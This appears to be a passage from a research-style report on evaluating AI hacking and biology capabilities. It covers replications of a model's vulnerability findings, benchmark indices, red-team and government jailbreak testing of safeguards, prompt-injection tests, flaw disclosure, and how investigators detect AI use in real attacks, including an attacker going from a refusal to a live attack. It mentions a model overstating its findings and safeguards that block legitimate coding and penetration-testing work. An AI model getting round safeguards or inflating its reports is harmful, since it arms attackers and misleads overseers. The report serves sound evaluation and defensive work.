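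METR argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop. Anthropic released its June 2026 model for general use as Fable 5, with extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity because of what it called the model's "powerful capabilities". Waiting for a trial as large as Active Site's would have delayed the decision to add those safeguards by a year or more.

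### Too weak or too artificial

Some biosecurity researchers think that trials understate the danger, partly because the participants use models badly. In the computer study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Real attackers might be more motivated or get better tools that others have built on top of the model. Still, the participants who used the models most did no better at growing cells, so more practice might not have helped much.

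Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak add in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If so, keeping novices out of the laboratory is a weak defense, even if the trial showed that they struggled.

Skeptics reply that the trials leave out much of what makes an attack hard. Active Site gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some tasks, and did not require anyone to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project. The computer study involved no laboratory work. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, also points out that the novices' accuracy remained low even with models. This point is weaker than it looks, because the questions were so hard that experts often failed them too.

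The well-stocked laboratory probably raised the success rate in both groups, since both had the same one. The trial therefore gives a poor estimate of how many people could carry out a real attack, but a fairer one of how much a model helps with the tasks tested. Poor use of models affects only the group that had access to them, so it directly reduces the measured benefit.

Neither study tested whether models help trained biologists, who already have the skills novices lack and may be able to attempt far more dangerous work. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with these experts now. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define when the task is to design something new, and the work needs closer oversight because its results could be dangerous.

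## Outside attempts to reproduce and weigh a developer's claims

Most people who doubted Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview in April 2026 could not run the model. They could only try other models on the same flaws, wait for reports from people with access, or look for effects in public records.

In an essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and David Lie said they thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but objected that the public had seen only its successes. They wanted to know how often the model flagged sound code before anyone filtered its output, because skilled people have to sort through the false alarms. They also suspected that the model would do worse on medical devices or industrial controls than on the popular software it was trained on, though an attacker with the right expertise might compensate for that. They asked for independent audits, mandatory publication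 of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

### Small models and the showcased flaws

Schneier and Lie cited AISLE, a security company that reported reproducing many of Anthropic's examples with small, cheap, public models. AISLE sells an AI system that finds and fixes flaws, so it benefits if customers think they don't need Mythos Preview.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, who founded AISLE, describes giving eight models the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, telling them that it handles data from the network, and asking them to look for security problems. All eight, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, found the flaw. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw is subtler and depends on how very large numbers wrap around. Fort again supplied the relevant code, with a hint to consider wraparound, and one of the eight models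 worked out the whole problem.

AISLE had therefore pointed the models to the right place in both cases. Finding a flaw is harder than recognizing one, because the searcher also has to reject all the sound code around it. A model that called everything vulnerable would have scored eight out of eight on the FreeBSD test. After a reader raised this problem, Fort gave six of the models the patched function, three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time. FreeBSD's kernel has about 35,000 source files, so wrongly flagging 1% of them would produce about 350 reports.

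AISLE then tried something closer to a real search, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. It built a simple scanner that has a cheap model describe each file in a program, look for flaws, and then review its own findings skeptically. Six models were given the whole 1,653-line file with the FreeBSD flaw. They found it in 13 of 18 runs, and wrongly reported it in one of 18 runs on the patched file. The scanner also went through the entire FreeBSD kernel in ten hours and found several real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old. The model calls for all this work cost less than $100.

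This is decent evidence that cheap models can find real bugs without being told where to look. But the kernel scan left hundreds of findings after the automatic review, and AISLE examined only the top 30 or 40, so the scan's overall false-alarm rate is unknown, as is the one Schneier and Lie wanted from Anthropic. Fort's follow-up results don't include the OpenBSD flaw, and the scanner reliably detected only a handful of 15 OpenSSL flaws AISLE found earlier with its full system. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* also reports that AISLE found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished searching it. Anthropic's search was evidently incomplete, but this doesn't show which company's system finds more for the same effort.

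Fort did not test whether the small models could build a working exploit. For its FreeBSD exploit, Mythos Preview needed to deliver more than 1,000 bytes of attack instructions through a flaw that accepts about 304 at a time, so it split them across 15 requests. None of the small models suggested this when Fort described the problem. Several proposed other solutions, but AISLE didn't test them. The Decoder noted that neither AISLE's work nor a second replication ruled out that Mythos Preview is better at building exploits.

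### curl and Firefox

The maintainers of two well-known programs had Mythos Preview's findings on their own code, and came to very different conclusions about the model.

The first program, curl, transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) recounts how curl's lead developer signed up for access, waited for weeks, and then accepted someone else's offer to run the scan. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of code. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false positives and one to be an ordinary bug. Epoch AI's summary, a little harshly, counts all four as false positives. The report also described about 20 other bugs, with few errors. Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing".

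Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so Mythos Preview was searching for flaws they had missed. Curl still had many more vulnerabilities, which casts doubt on Epoch AI's suggestion in June that the result meant earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. Curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of them introduced in 2001, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. The October release fixed another 22, including curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*.

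A single scan had evidently missed many flaws, but that is weak evidence about the model, because many people searched curl afterwards and nobody recorded how much effort each of them made. The same problem affects a claim in AISLE (2026), *AISLE Discovers 6 New CVEs in curl*. The company says it found six of June's 18 flaws, while researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each. AISLE may have a better system or may have searched longer.

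Firefox's results were much larger. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the browser's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. They credited Mythos Preview with 271 of the April fixes, all in Firefox 150. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called that "an extraordinary number". The model also found about a third of another 111 bugs, which would bring its total to roughly 310, or nearly three quarters of the April fixes. The rest came from outside reporters, other models and older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to find failures.

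Mozilla came closer than AISLE or curl to a fair comparison, because it built an automated pipeline for finding bugs and ran it first with Claude Opus 4.6, then with Mythos Preview. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, uses the monthly bug totals to separate the effect of the pipeline from that of the new model. The total rose from about 25 to about 65 with the pipeline and Opus 4.6, and then far higher with Mythos Preview, so the pipeline and the new model both seem to have made a large difference.

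This is a reasonable rough estimate, but Mozilla didn't hold the effort constant. Its staff were improving and expanding the pipeline over the same months, and more than 100 people contributed code to the project. The totals also count bugs in the month Mozilla shipped the fix, so April's total may reflect more than a month of searching. Opus 4.6 had the first chance at the easy bugs, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction.

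Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity. It bases that rating on the kind of crash a bug causes and generally doesn't build exploits to check. An attacker would usually need to combine several such bugs to take over a computer. Mozilla published 12 of the bug reports months earlier than it normally would so that outsiders could judge the quality of the findings.

The results for curl and Firefox may not contradict each other. Firefox is a much larger program with many more places where bugs could be, and its own engineers spent months tuning the search, while curl was scanned once by an outsider.

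### Reports from partners and vendors

Security companies with early access were mostly enthusiastic. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs in its products, compared with its usual five to ten a month. About 30% of the models' findings were false positives, but this rate fell as the company gave the models more information about its systems. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, found Mythos Preview "extremely powerful" for auditing source code but less so for validating exploits, and said it sometimes overstated the importance of its findings.

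These companies sell security products, and Epoch AI warns that the Glasswing partners among them also received free credits from Anthropic. Their criticisms are therefore more persuasive than their praise. The bug totals are also weak evidence about Mythos Preview in particular, because Palo Alto Networks used OpenAI's models as well, and the 16 Windows flaws Microsoft announced the same week came from a system that combines several models.

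### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI collected the public evidence in June. It combined about 15 benchmarks into one index of hacking skill, adapting the method behind its general index of AI capabilities. That method gives each model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α* that reflects how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The method finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores at once. It can compare two models that never took the same test if other models' scores link their tests.

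Epoch AI first had to adjust some benchmarks. ExploitGym, for example, tests whether models can exploit 898 real flaws, but its creators estimated that only 60–70% can be exploited in the way the test requires, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score.

Mythos Preview achieved its score about seven months before the trend since early 2025 would have reached it, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

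Many people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal, and Epoch AI found two reasons for this. Several of the benchmarks they cited were nearly saturated, and the UK's AI Security Institute had tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, an early one that was close to GPT-5.5 and a newer one that was much stronger. (Epoch AI calls the newer one the "April" version, although the institute's April results came from the early one.) Mozilla's 271 bugs also came from an early version, according to its *The zero-days are numbered*.

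The index has some weaknesses. Several scores come from the developers' own tests, including one on which Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview exploited every flaw. A single number also makes sense only if hacking is roughly one skill, but the small models in AISLE's tests ranked differently from task to task. One correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but called the vulnerable OpenBSD code safe. Most importantly, the benchmarks mainly measure how well a model exploits flaws, so a high score is not good evidence that it finds more of them.

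### What a rise in CVEs can show

Epoch AI had no good benchmark for finding software flaws, so it used the CVE catalogue. It counted high- and critical-severity entries from 21 notable organizations, such as Microsoft, Apple, Linux and Mozilla. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

The timing suggests that Mythos Preview was responsible, but spending rose at the same time. Anthropic's partners had free credits to use, and OpenAI had started a similar program. Suppose a company finds ten flaws a month for $10,000, then gets a new model and enough credits to find 36 a month for $36,000. Its total has risen by 260%, but each flaw costs the same as before. With the larger budget, the old model might have done as well. It might also have done somewhat worse, because flaws get harder to find once the easy ones are gone, and in that case the new model would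 be an improvement even at the same cost per flaw. The totals alone aren't enough to tell which is true.

CVE counts are also an uneven measure. Mozilla put 316 Firefox bugs, including the 271 from Mythos Preview, under three CVEs. Linux, by contrast, has assigned CVEs to thousands of routine fixes, according to the notes to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026).

The numbers kept rising after June. According to Epoch AI (2026), the 21 organizations published about 1,550 serious CVEs that month and 2,500 in July, around five times the highest monthly total before the announcement. Across all organizations, the monthly total averaged about 1,630 in 2025 and reached nearly 8,000 in November 2026. The spring rise was clearly more than a brief burst around Anthropic's announcement. But by autumn many people had access to strong models from several companies, so these later figures are even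 weaker evidence about Mythos Preview itself. The rise across all organizations also began before the announcement. The March total was already higher than April's, although Anthropic and its partners were using the model before April 7.

### Better at exploiting, less clearly at finding

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was unclear. This distinction explains much of the dispute, because AISLE and Stenberg had mainly tested whether the model finds flaws that other tools can't, while the jump from two successful Firefox exploits to 181 came from testing what it can do with flaws already found.

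One result bears more directly on finding flaws. In an Anthropic benchmark, models look for vulnerabilities in open-source software and try to exploit them, with a crash as the lowest level of success. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. That is a real improvement, though far smaller than the one in exploits. The benchmark is unpublished, so outsiders can't rerun it.

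New evidence from curl complicates Epoch AI's view that the model's main practical advantage in finding flaws might be fewer false alarms and better judgment of severity. In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a free service for open-source projects, reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers accepted five of them (11%) as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the reported flaw.

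The service correctly identified a problem in 41 of 45 cases, or 91%, close to the 94% "true positive rate" on Anthropic's dashboard. But it wrongly classed most of them as vulnerabilities, at least by the maintainers' standards, which had recently become stricter. Stenberg didn't know which model the service used, and Anthropic may have filtered the findings before sending them, so these figures can't be taken as the unfiltered error rate that Schneier and Lie wanted. They also show that such a rate would mean little without a definition of a false alarm.

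If cheap public models could already find most of the same flaws, then Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview protected people mainly from the exploits it could write. But Wiblin argues that society's response should depend on what AI can do and where it is heading, and that if other models are just as capable, the danger is spreading faster. Wiblin also retracted an April claim that Mythos Preview could "break into almost any computer on Earth", because a model that finds serious flaws in a system may still be unable to combine enough of them to get in.

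### A fair comparison

A controlled experiment could settle whether Mythos Preview finds more flaws than older models for the same money. The organizers would choose perhaps 30 programs, including some that experts have searched heavily, some they have neglected, and some of the specialized kind that worried Schneier and Lie. They would give Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview identical copies of the code, so that neither model's earlier work affected the other's results. The code would have to be recent to limit contamination.

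Both models would get the same budget in dollars, because an equal number of tokens would favor the more expensive model. The organizers should repeat the search at several budgets, since the cheaper model might catch up when the budget allows more attempts. They should also run both models in one standard harness, and then run each in the best harness available for it.

Reviewers would then judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them. Someone would first need to put the reports into a common format, because length and style could reveal the model. The organizers would mix in some code with known flaws and the same code after patching, to measure how often each model misses a real flaw or flags a repaired one. They would pay the reviewers rather than send everything to maintainers. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that by late May curl was already getting more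 than one security report a day, and dealing with them took up almost all of the lead developer's time.

The main results would be the number of distinct, confirmed vulnerabilities per dollar and the hours of review each one took. The overlap between the models' findings would also help estimate how many flaws exist in total. If Opus 4.6 found 40 flaws and Mythos Preview found 50, with 20 in common, a standard method from wildlife surveys would give an estimate of 40 × 50 / 20, or 100. The true total would probably be higher, because both models tend to find the same easy flaws. The 30 flaws that only Mythos Preview found would be the best evidence for restricting it, if Opus 4.6 still missed them with a larger budget.

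Mozilla could run much of this experiment on Firefox, since it says swapping models in its pipeline is trivial. It would need to start both models on the same version of the browser and record what each search cost.

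## Attacks on safeguards by red teams and outside researchers

Two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Anthropic relied on safeguards to stop attackers from using the model's hacking skills. Red teams test such safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works on many different forbidden requests without having to be redesigned for each one.

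### Testing a claim that safeguards hold

Before testing such a claim, testers have to decide what kind of attacker to assume, how much time and money that attacker has, which safeguards will be in use, and what counts as a breach. They then attack the system and grade the results. The developer fixes the weaknesses, and the testers attack again to see whether the fixes work.

OpenAI warns that a test with simple prompts supports claims only about unsophisticated attackers. A test with an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the danger.

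The system under attack may have several layers of safeguards. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the first layer is the model's training to refuse, which is the only layer covered by a test of the model alone. A fast classifier also sends conversations about hacking or biology to a second AI model, which blocks dangerous answers. The two larger GPT-5.6 models have more classifiers that monitor their internal activity as they write, and OpenAI can restrict or ban suspicious accounts.

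OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of GPU time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. It graded the best one by how many tasks the model could then solve in CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, because a jailbreak is less useful to an attacker if it makes the model less capable. With blocking turned off, the jailbreak barely lowered the share of tasks solved, from 83.6% to 83.0%. With the safeguards on, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak, and none after OpenAI's fixes. The last result is good evidence that OpenAI stopped this jailbreak, but not that it would stop a different one.

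People can also disagree about whether a breach has happened. The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release, having learned that Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration.

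Amazon's method got the model to do something its filters should block, but it gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, so whether it was a breach depends on the definition. Anthropic classed it as minor but trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding work more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

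In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of hacking jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools starts at level 0 regardless of the other factors, so the same jailbreak's rating can fall as rival models improve. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but anyone assessing how well the safeguards work should also count the failures at level 0.

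### Who attacks the safeguards, and what they have found

The people who attack safeguards differ in what they can see, what they gain and what they can tell the public.

| Testers | Access | Incentive | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company teams | Unreleased models and all safeguards | Want a safe product, but work for the company that wants to launch it | The company decides |
| Hired experts | Often more than a real attacker has | Fees and repeat business | Usually need the company's approval |
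| Government institutes | Often more than a real attacker has | Public duty, but depend on companies for early access | Publish findings without attack details |
| Bounty participants | The product, or safeguards awaiting release | Money for a successful attack | Usually under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Unpaid researchers | The public product | Reputation, curiosity or public interest | Free to publish, at some legal risk |

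According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company pays outside assessors regardless of what they find, but reviews and approves their publications. Bounties reward successful attacks, which gives participants a stronger reason to keep trying. But Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires all participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the public learns of most results only if the company announces them.

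Government testers have produced some of the least favorable results. In the spring of 2026, the UK's AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI's system card for the model reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request the company had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not check the final setup because the version it received had a configuration problem. The system card also reports that the final setup blocked every verified high-severity hacking jailbreak from the company's hired red teams. Both results can be true, but a reader who saw only the second would have too much confidence in the safeguards.

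OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 more heavily. Four private red-teaming organizations attacked the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI says it addressed all their findings before launch. To its credit, OpenAI also published the results from AISI, which found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own tests, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's skills intact. OpenAI worked to block the ones AISI had reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

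The private teams and AISI could read the reasoning of the model that checks for dangerous answers and immediately see how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. Real attackers can't do either, so they would probably need longer. But a government or a large criminal group could pay for even several weeks of expert work.

Safeguards have improved. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, although testers eventually broke every system. The improvement came from work on the safeguards. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, since general ability explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance. UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) gives a similar account of AISI's December findings and adds that protection varied between companies.

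With automation, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak may fall again. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Less sophisticated methods still work. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention research in which one of them combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers.

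### What finding nothing can show

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that bounty testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, according to Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026). The company added that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and no attempt affects another, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, since at any higher rate the testers would probably have seen a success. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

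If all 300 test attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an attacker who also made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the upper bound to one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

If we treat each of Fable 5's 1,000 hours as a separate attempt, the upper bound is 0.3% per hour, or about one universal jailbreak every 330 hours. But the hours were probably not separate attempts, because one person may spend a week on one idea. If 20 people each worked for 50 hours, it might be fairer to count 20 attempts. The upper bound would then be about 14%, so perhaps as many as one in seven people of similar skill could succeed in 50 hours. To choose between these readings, outsiders would need to know how many people took part, how skilled they were and how long each person tried.

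Attackers who adapt break the assumptions behind both calculations. They learn from each refusal and change the next attempt, so the 301st attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Testers may also fail 300 times for the same reason, because they all use methods the developer already knows how to block. If someone invents a new method, the success rate could jump from almost zero to almost 100% in a day, without any change to the system.

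The same problem affects tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. The model's user is then the victim. GPT-5.6 Sol got a perfect score against OpenAI's collection of known attacks through connected services, and 91% on a harder set involving search and other tools. These tests check whether old attacks still fail. To look for new ones, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-Red, which improves its attacks by practicing against other models.

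An average success rate can also hide the most dangerous result. If one attempt in 10,000 produces a universal jailbreak and the rest fail, the average is 0.01%. Once the finder shares that jailbreak, anyone can use it, and it may work nearly every time until the developer notices.

OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6% of the cybersecurity examples in a deliberately difficult test. If it missed each dangerous request independently, an attacker who needed five such requests would get them all through only about 0.03% of the time. But a universal jailbreak can make the system miss all five, so the attacker's chance of success then depends mainly on finding one.

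This is why OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work for a single task. It argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that the effort required would grow exponentially if each exchange needed a new jailbreak. This holds if one failure ends the attack, for instance because OpenAI bans the account. If the attacker can retry each exchange, the effort grows only in proportion to the number of exchanges. The argument therefore depends on how quickly OpenAI detects and bans attackers, which outsiders can't measure from the share of requests it blocks.

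### Reporting a flaw in an AI system

Coordinated disclosure works less well for AI systems than for ordinary software, partly because many AI flaws affect several models. A jailbreak may work on competitors' models and on products that other companies have built with them. If the finder publishes once the first developer has fixed the flaw, the other models and products may still be vulnerable. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling out forms.

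In 2025, the US government's testing center found two new flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Its attack combined ordinary software flaws with a way of hijacking the agent and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. But a jailbreak may have no clear patch, because there may be no single faulty line of code to correct. The developer can train the model or a classifier to recognize the attack, but a variation may still get through, and a broader filter will block more legitimate work. Google says that such fixes need long-term effort across several disciplines, and that disclosure programs are therefore the wrong approach. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

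AI systems can give different answers to the same input. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer 2% of the time, a developer who tries it ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing one. A useful report must therefore include the number of attempts and how often the flaw appeared. It should also identify the exact model, settings and date, since developers often update models and filters.

In March 2025, 34 researchers proposed a system for reporting flaws in AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Two of them, Longpre and Appel (2025), summarize the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Researchers would use a standard report that includes how often the flaw appears. Developers would accept reports about safety as well as security, pay bounties for them, and protect researchers who follow published rules. A central body would send each report to every affected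 company and set a publication date, which would be later for sensitive flaws.

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 prominent reporting systems and found that only three let people report anonymously. The forms also varied in length, with seven fields in one and 53 in another.

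Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to let people send one report to many organizations. Users answer at least six questions, and others appear only where they apply. When it launched in July 2026, it was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few recipients. One of them is CERT/CC, a long-established center for coordinating software disclosures. CERT/CC's experts can contact affected companies and issue CVEs, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. This arrangement comes close to the central body proposed in 2025, but it can't make a developer respond.

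In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI), with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may be part of the reason some developers don't respond more fully, since a record that the company knew about a danger could help someone prove negligence. They also object that developers grade the severity of reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and that a company that advertises its safeguards has a reason to grade low. They want developers to publish their criteria and allow appeals to independent experts.

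Disputes over jailbreak claims may go unresolved without an agreed process for testing them. Soon after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic publicly disputed an outsider's claim to have jailbroken it. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* observed that such disputes tend to involve little reproducible evidence. A neutral body could have tested the method privately and announced whether it worked, without telling attackers how to use it.

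### Safe harbors and misuse disguised as research

To find out whether a model will help with an attack, a researcher usually has to ask it for that help, which breaks most developers' usage rules. The researcher may lose the account or face legal action. Longpre and Appel add that a company could use broad bans on "reverse engineering" or automated data collection against legitimate work. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council warned that existing legal protections for software security testing don't clearly cover research on harmful or biased outputs.

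A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or loss of access. By 2026, some developers offered partial safe harbors. Anthropic, for example, invites good-faith researchers to report vulnerabilities in its systems under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. But companies often exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary security programs, so a researcher who can safely report a leaked database may have no clear protection when reporting a jailbreak. A promise from one company also doesn't bind other companies whose models share the flaw.

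Anthropic's channel for reporting jailbreaks in Fable 5 that enable hacking, opened after the dispute with the government, is less restrictive in some ways. Anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, publish the findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Anthropic pays nothing for these reports, and its program for jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons remains confidential. There is good reason to keep such methods secret while they still work, but once the developer has fixed a flaw, a permanent ban on saying that it existed is harder to justify.

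Developers worry that attackers will pose as researchers. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, ask a model for the same exploits a criminal would. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorization, which a classifier can't reliably determine from the request. Anthropic therefore blocks much of this work on Fable 5. An unconditional safe harbor would give attackers an excuse, so Longpre and Appel would protect only people who follow the developer's published rules. Those rules could, for example, forbid attacks on real systems and require researchers to report dangerous results promptly.

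OpenAI lets people who verify their identity do more hacking work, but continues to monitor them. This helps defenders but suits some critics poorly, because they would have to identify themselves to the company they want to criticize and rely on it for continued access. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would verify the identities of people who submit jailbreaks. If developers accepted its checks, researchers could remain anonymous to the companies, and the clearinghouse could still identify anyone who broke the rules.

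## Evidence from real attacks and incidents

Red teams can show what a determined person could get out of a model, but investigators can learn what attackers do with AI only from the accounts, code and damage that real attacks leave behind. Most of that material is private, and victims rarely have the part that would show whether AI was involved.

### How investigators tell whether attackers used AI

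The developer's account logs are usually the best evidence. When an attacker works through Claude Code, for example, Anthropic can read the prompts, the model's replies and the commands it ran. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), by three Anthropic researchers, uses such records to match the activity of 832 banned accounts to 482 known attack techniques. Victims can't see these records. They see a login with a stolen password or a strange command on a server, and the command looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. According to CSIS, 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 used no malware, so victims often don't have the attacker's code to examine.

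| Evidence | Who can see it | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account logs | The developer | What the attacker asked for and what the model did | They cover only one company's models |
| Prompts found in malware or on an attacker's server | Whoever recovers the files | That the attacker built AI into the attack | Investigators rarely find them |
| Style of code or text | Victims and security firms | A hint that a model wrote it | People can write the same way |
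| Speed of the attack | Victims and the developer | That the attacker automated something | Ordinary scripts are fast too |
| Traces on the victim's systems | The victim and its investigators | How the attacker got in and what they took | They reveal little about AI |

Developers also see only some of the evidence. In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, one operator used both Claude Code and ChatGPT, so Anthropic and OpenAI would each have had only some of the logs. CSIS reports that the operator went from Claude's refusal to a live attack in 40 minutes, a detail that could only come from a record of the conversation. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no developer has any logs.

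Logs can also point to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign using stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a model through someone's account. The activity appeared to come from the keys' owners.

Prompts inside malware are strong evidence that the attackers used AI, because anyone who obtains the file can read them. CSIS gives the example of LAMEHUG, malware from the Russian group APT28 that contained ready-made prompts for gathering information. Such prompts don't show whether AI improved the malware, and CrowdStrike found that it did not make LAMEHUG meaningfully more effective or sophisticated.

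The style of the code is a weaker clue of AI use. CSIS mentions two kinds of ransomware, FunkLocker and RALord, that share encryption flaws found in templates from WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals. Shared flaws are stronger evidence than tidy comments, though one group may have copied the other. AI also makes it harder to identify the people behind an attack, because it removes the habits of language and programming that analysts look for.

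Speed is good evidence of automation, but criminals had fast scanning scripts long before they had chatbots.

### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In April 2025, two researchers from the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of Safe Security, which sells AI-based tools for managing cyber risk, published the working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). It counted 2,811 ransomware events and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to groups that use AI.

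Siegel and colleagues labelled eight ransomware groups as AI-enabled, added up the attacks recorded for each, and divided by the total. They didn't describe checking individual attacks for signs of AI, or define what a group had to do to count as AI-enabled.

The evidence for the label was poor. Four of the groups, LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, account for 1,707 of the 2,272 events. For these groups, the paper's table cites only advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. None of those advisories mentions AI, according to Gooding (2025) in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*. For Akira, with another 314 events, the table cites a web page warning that the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", the year after the attacks in the count.

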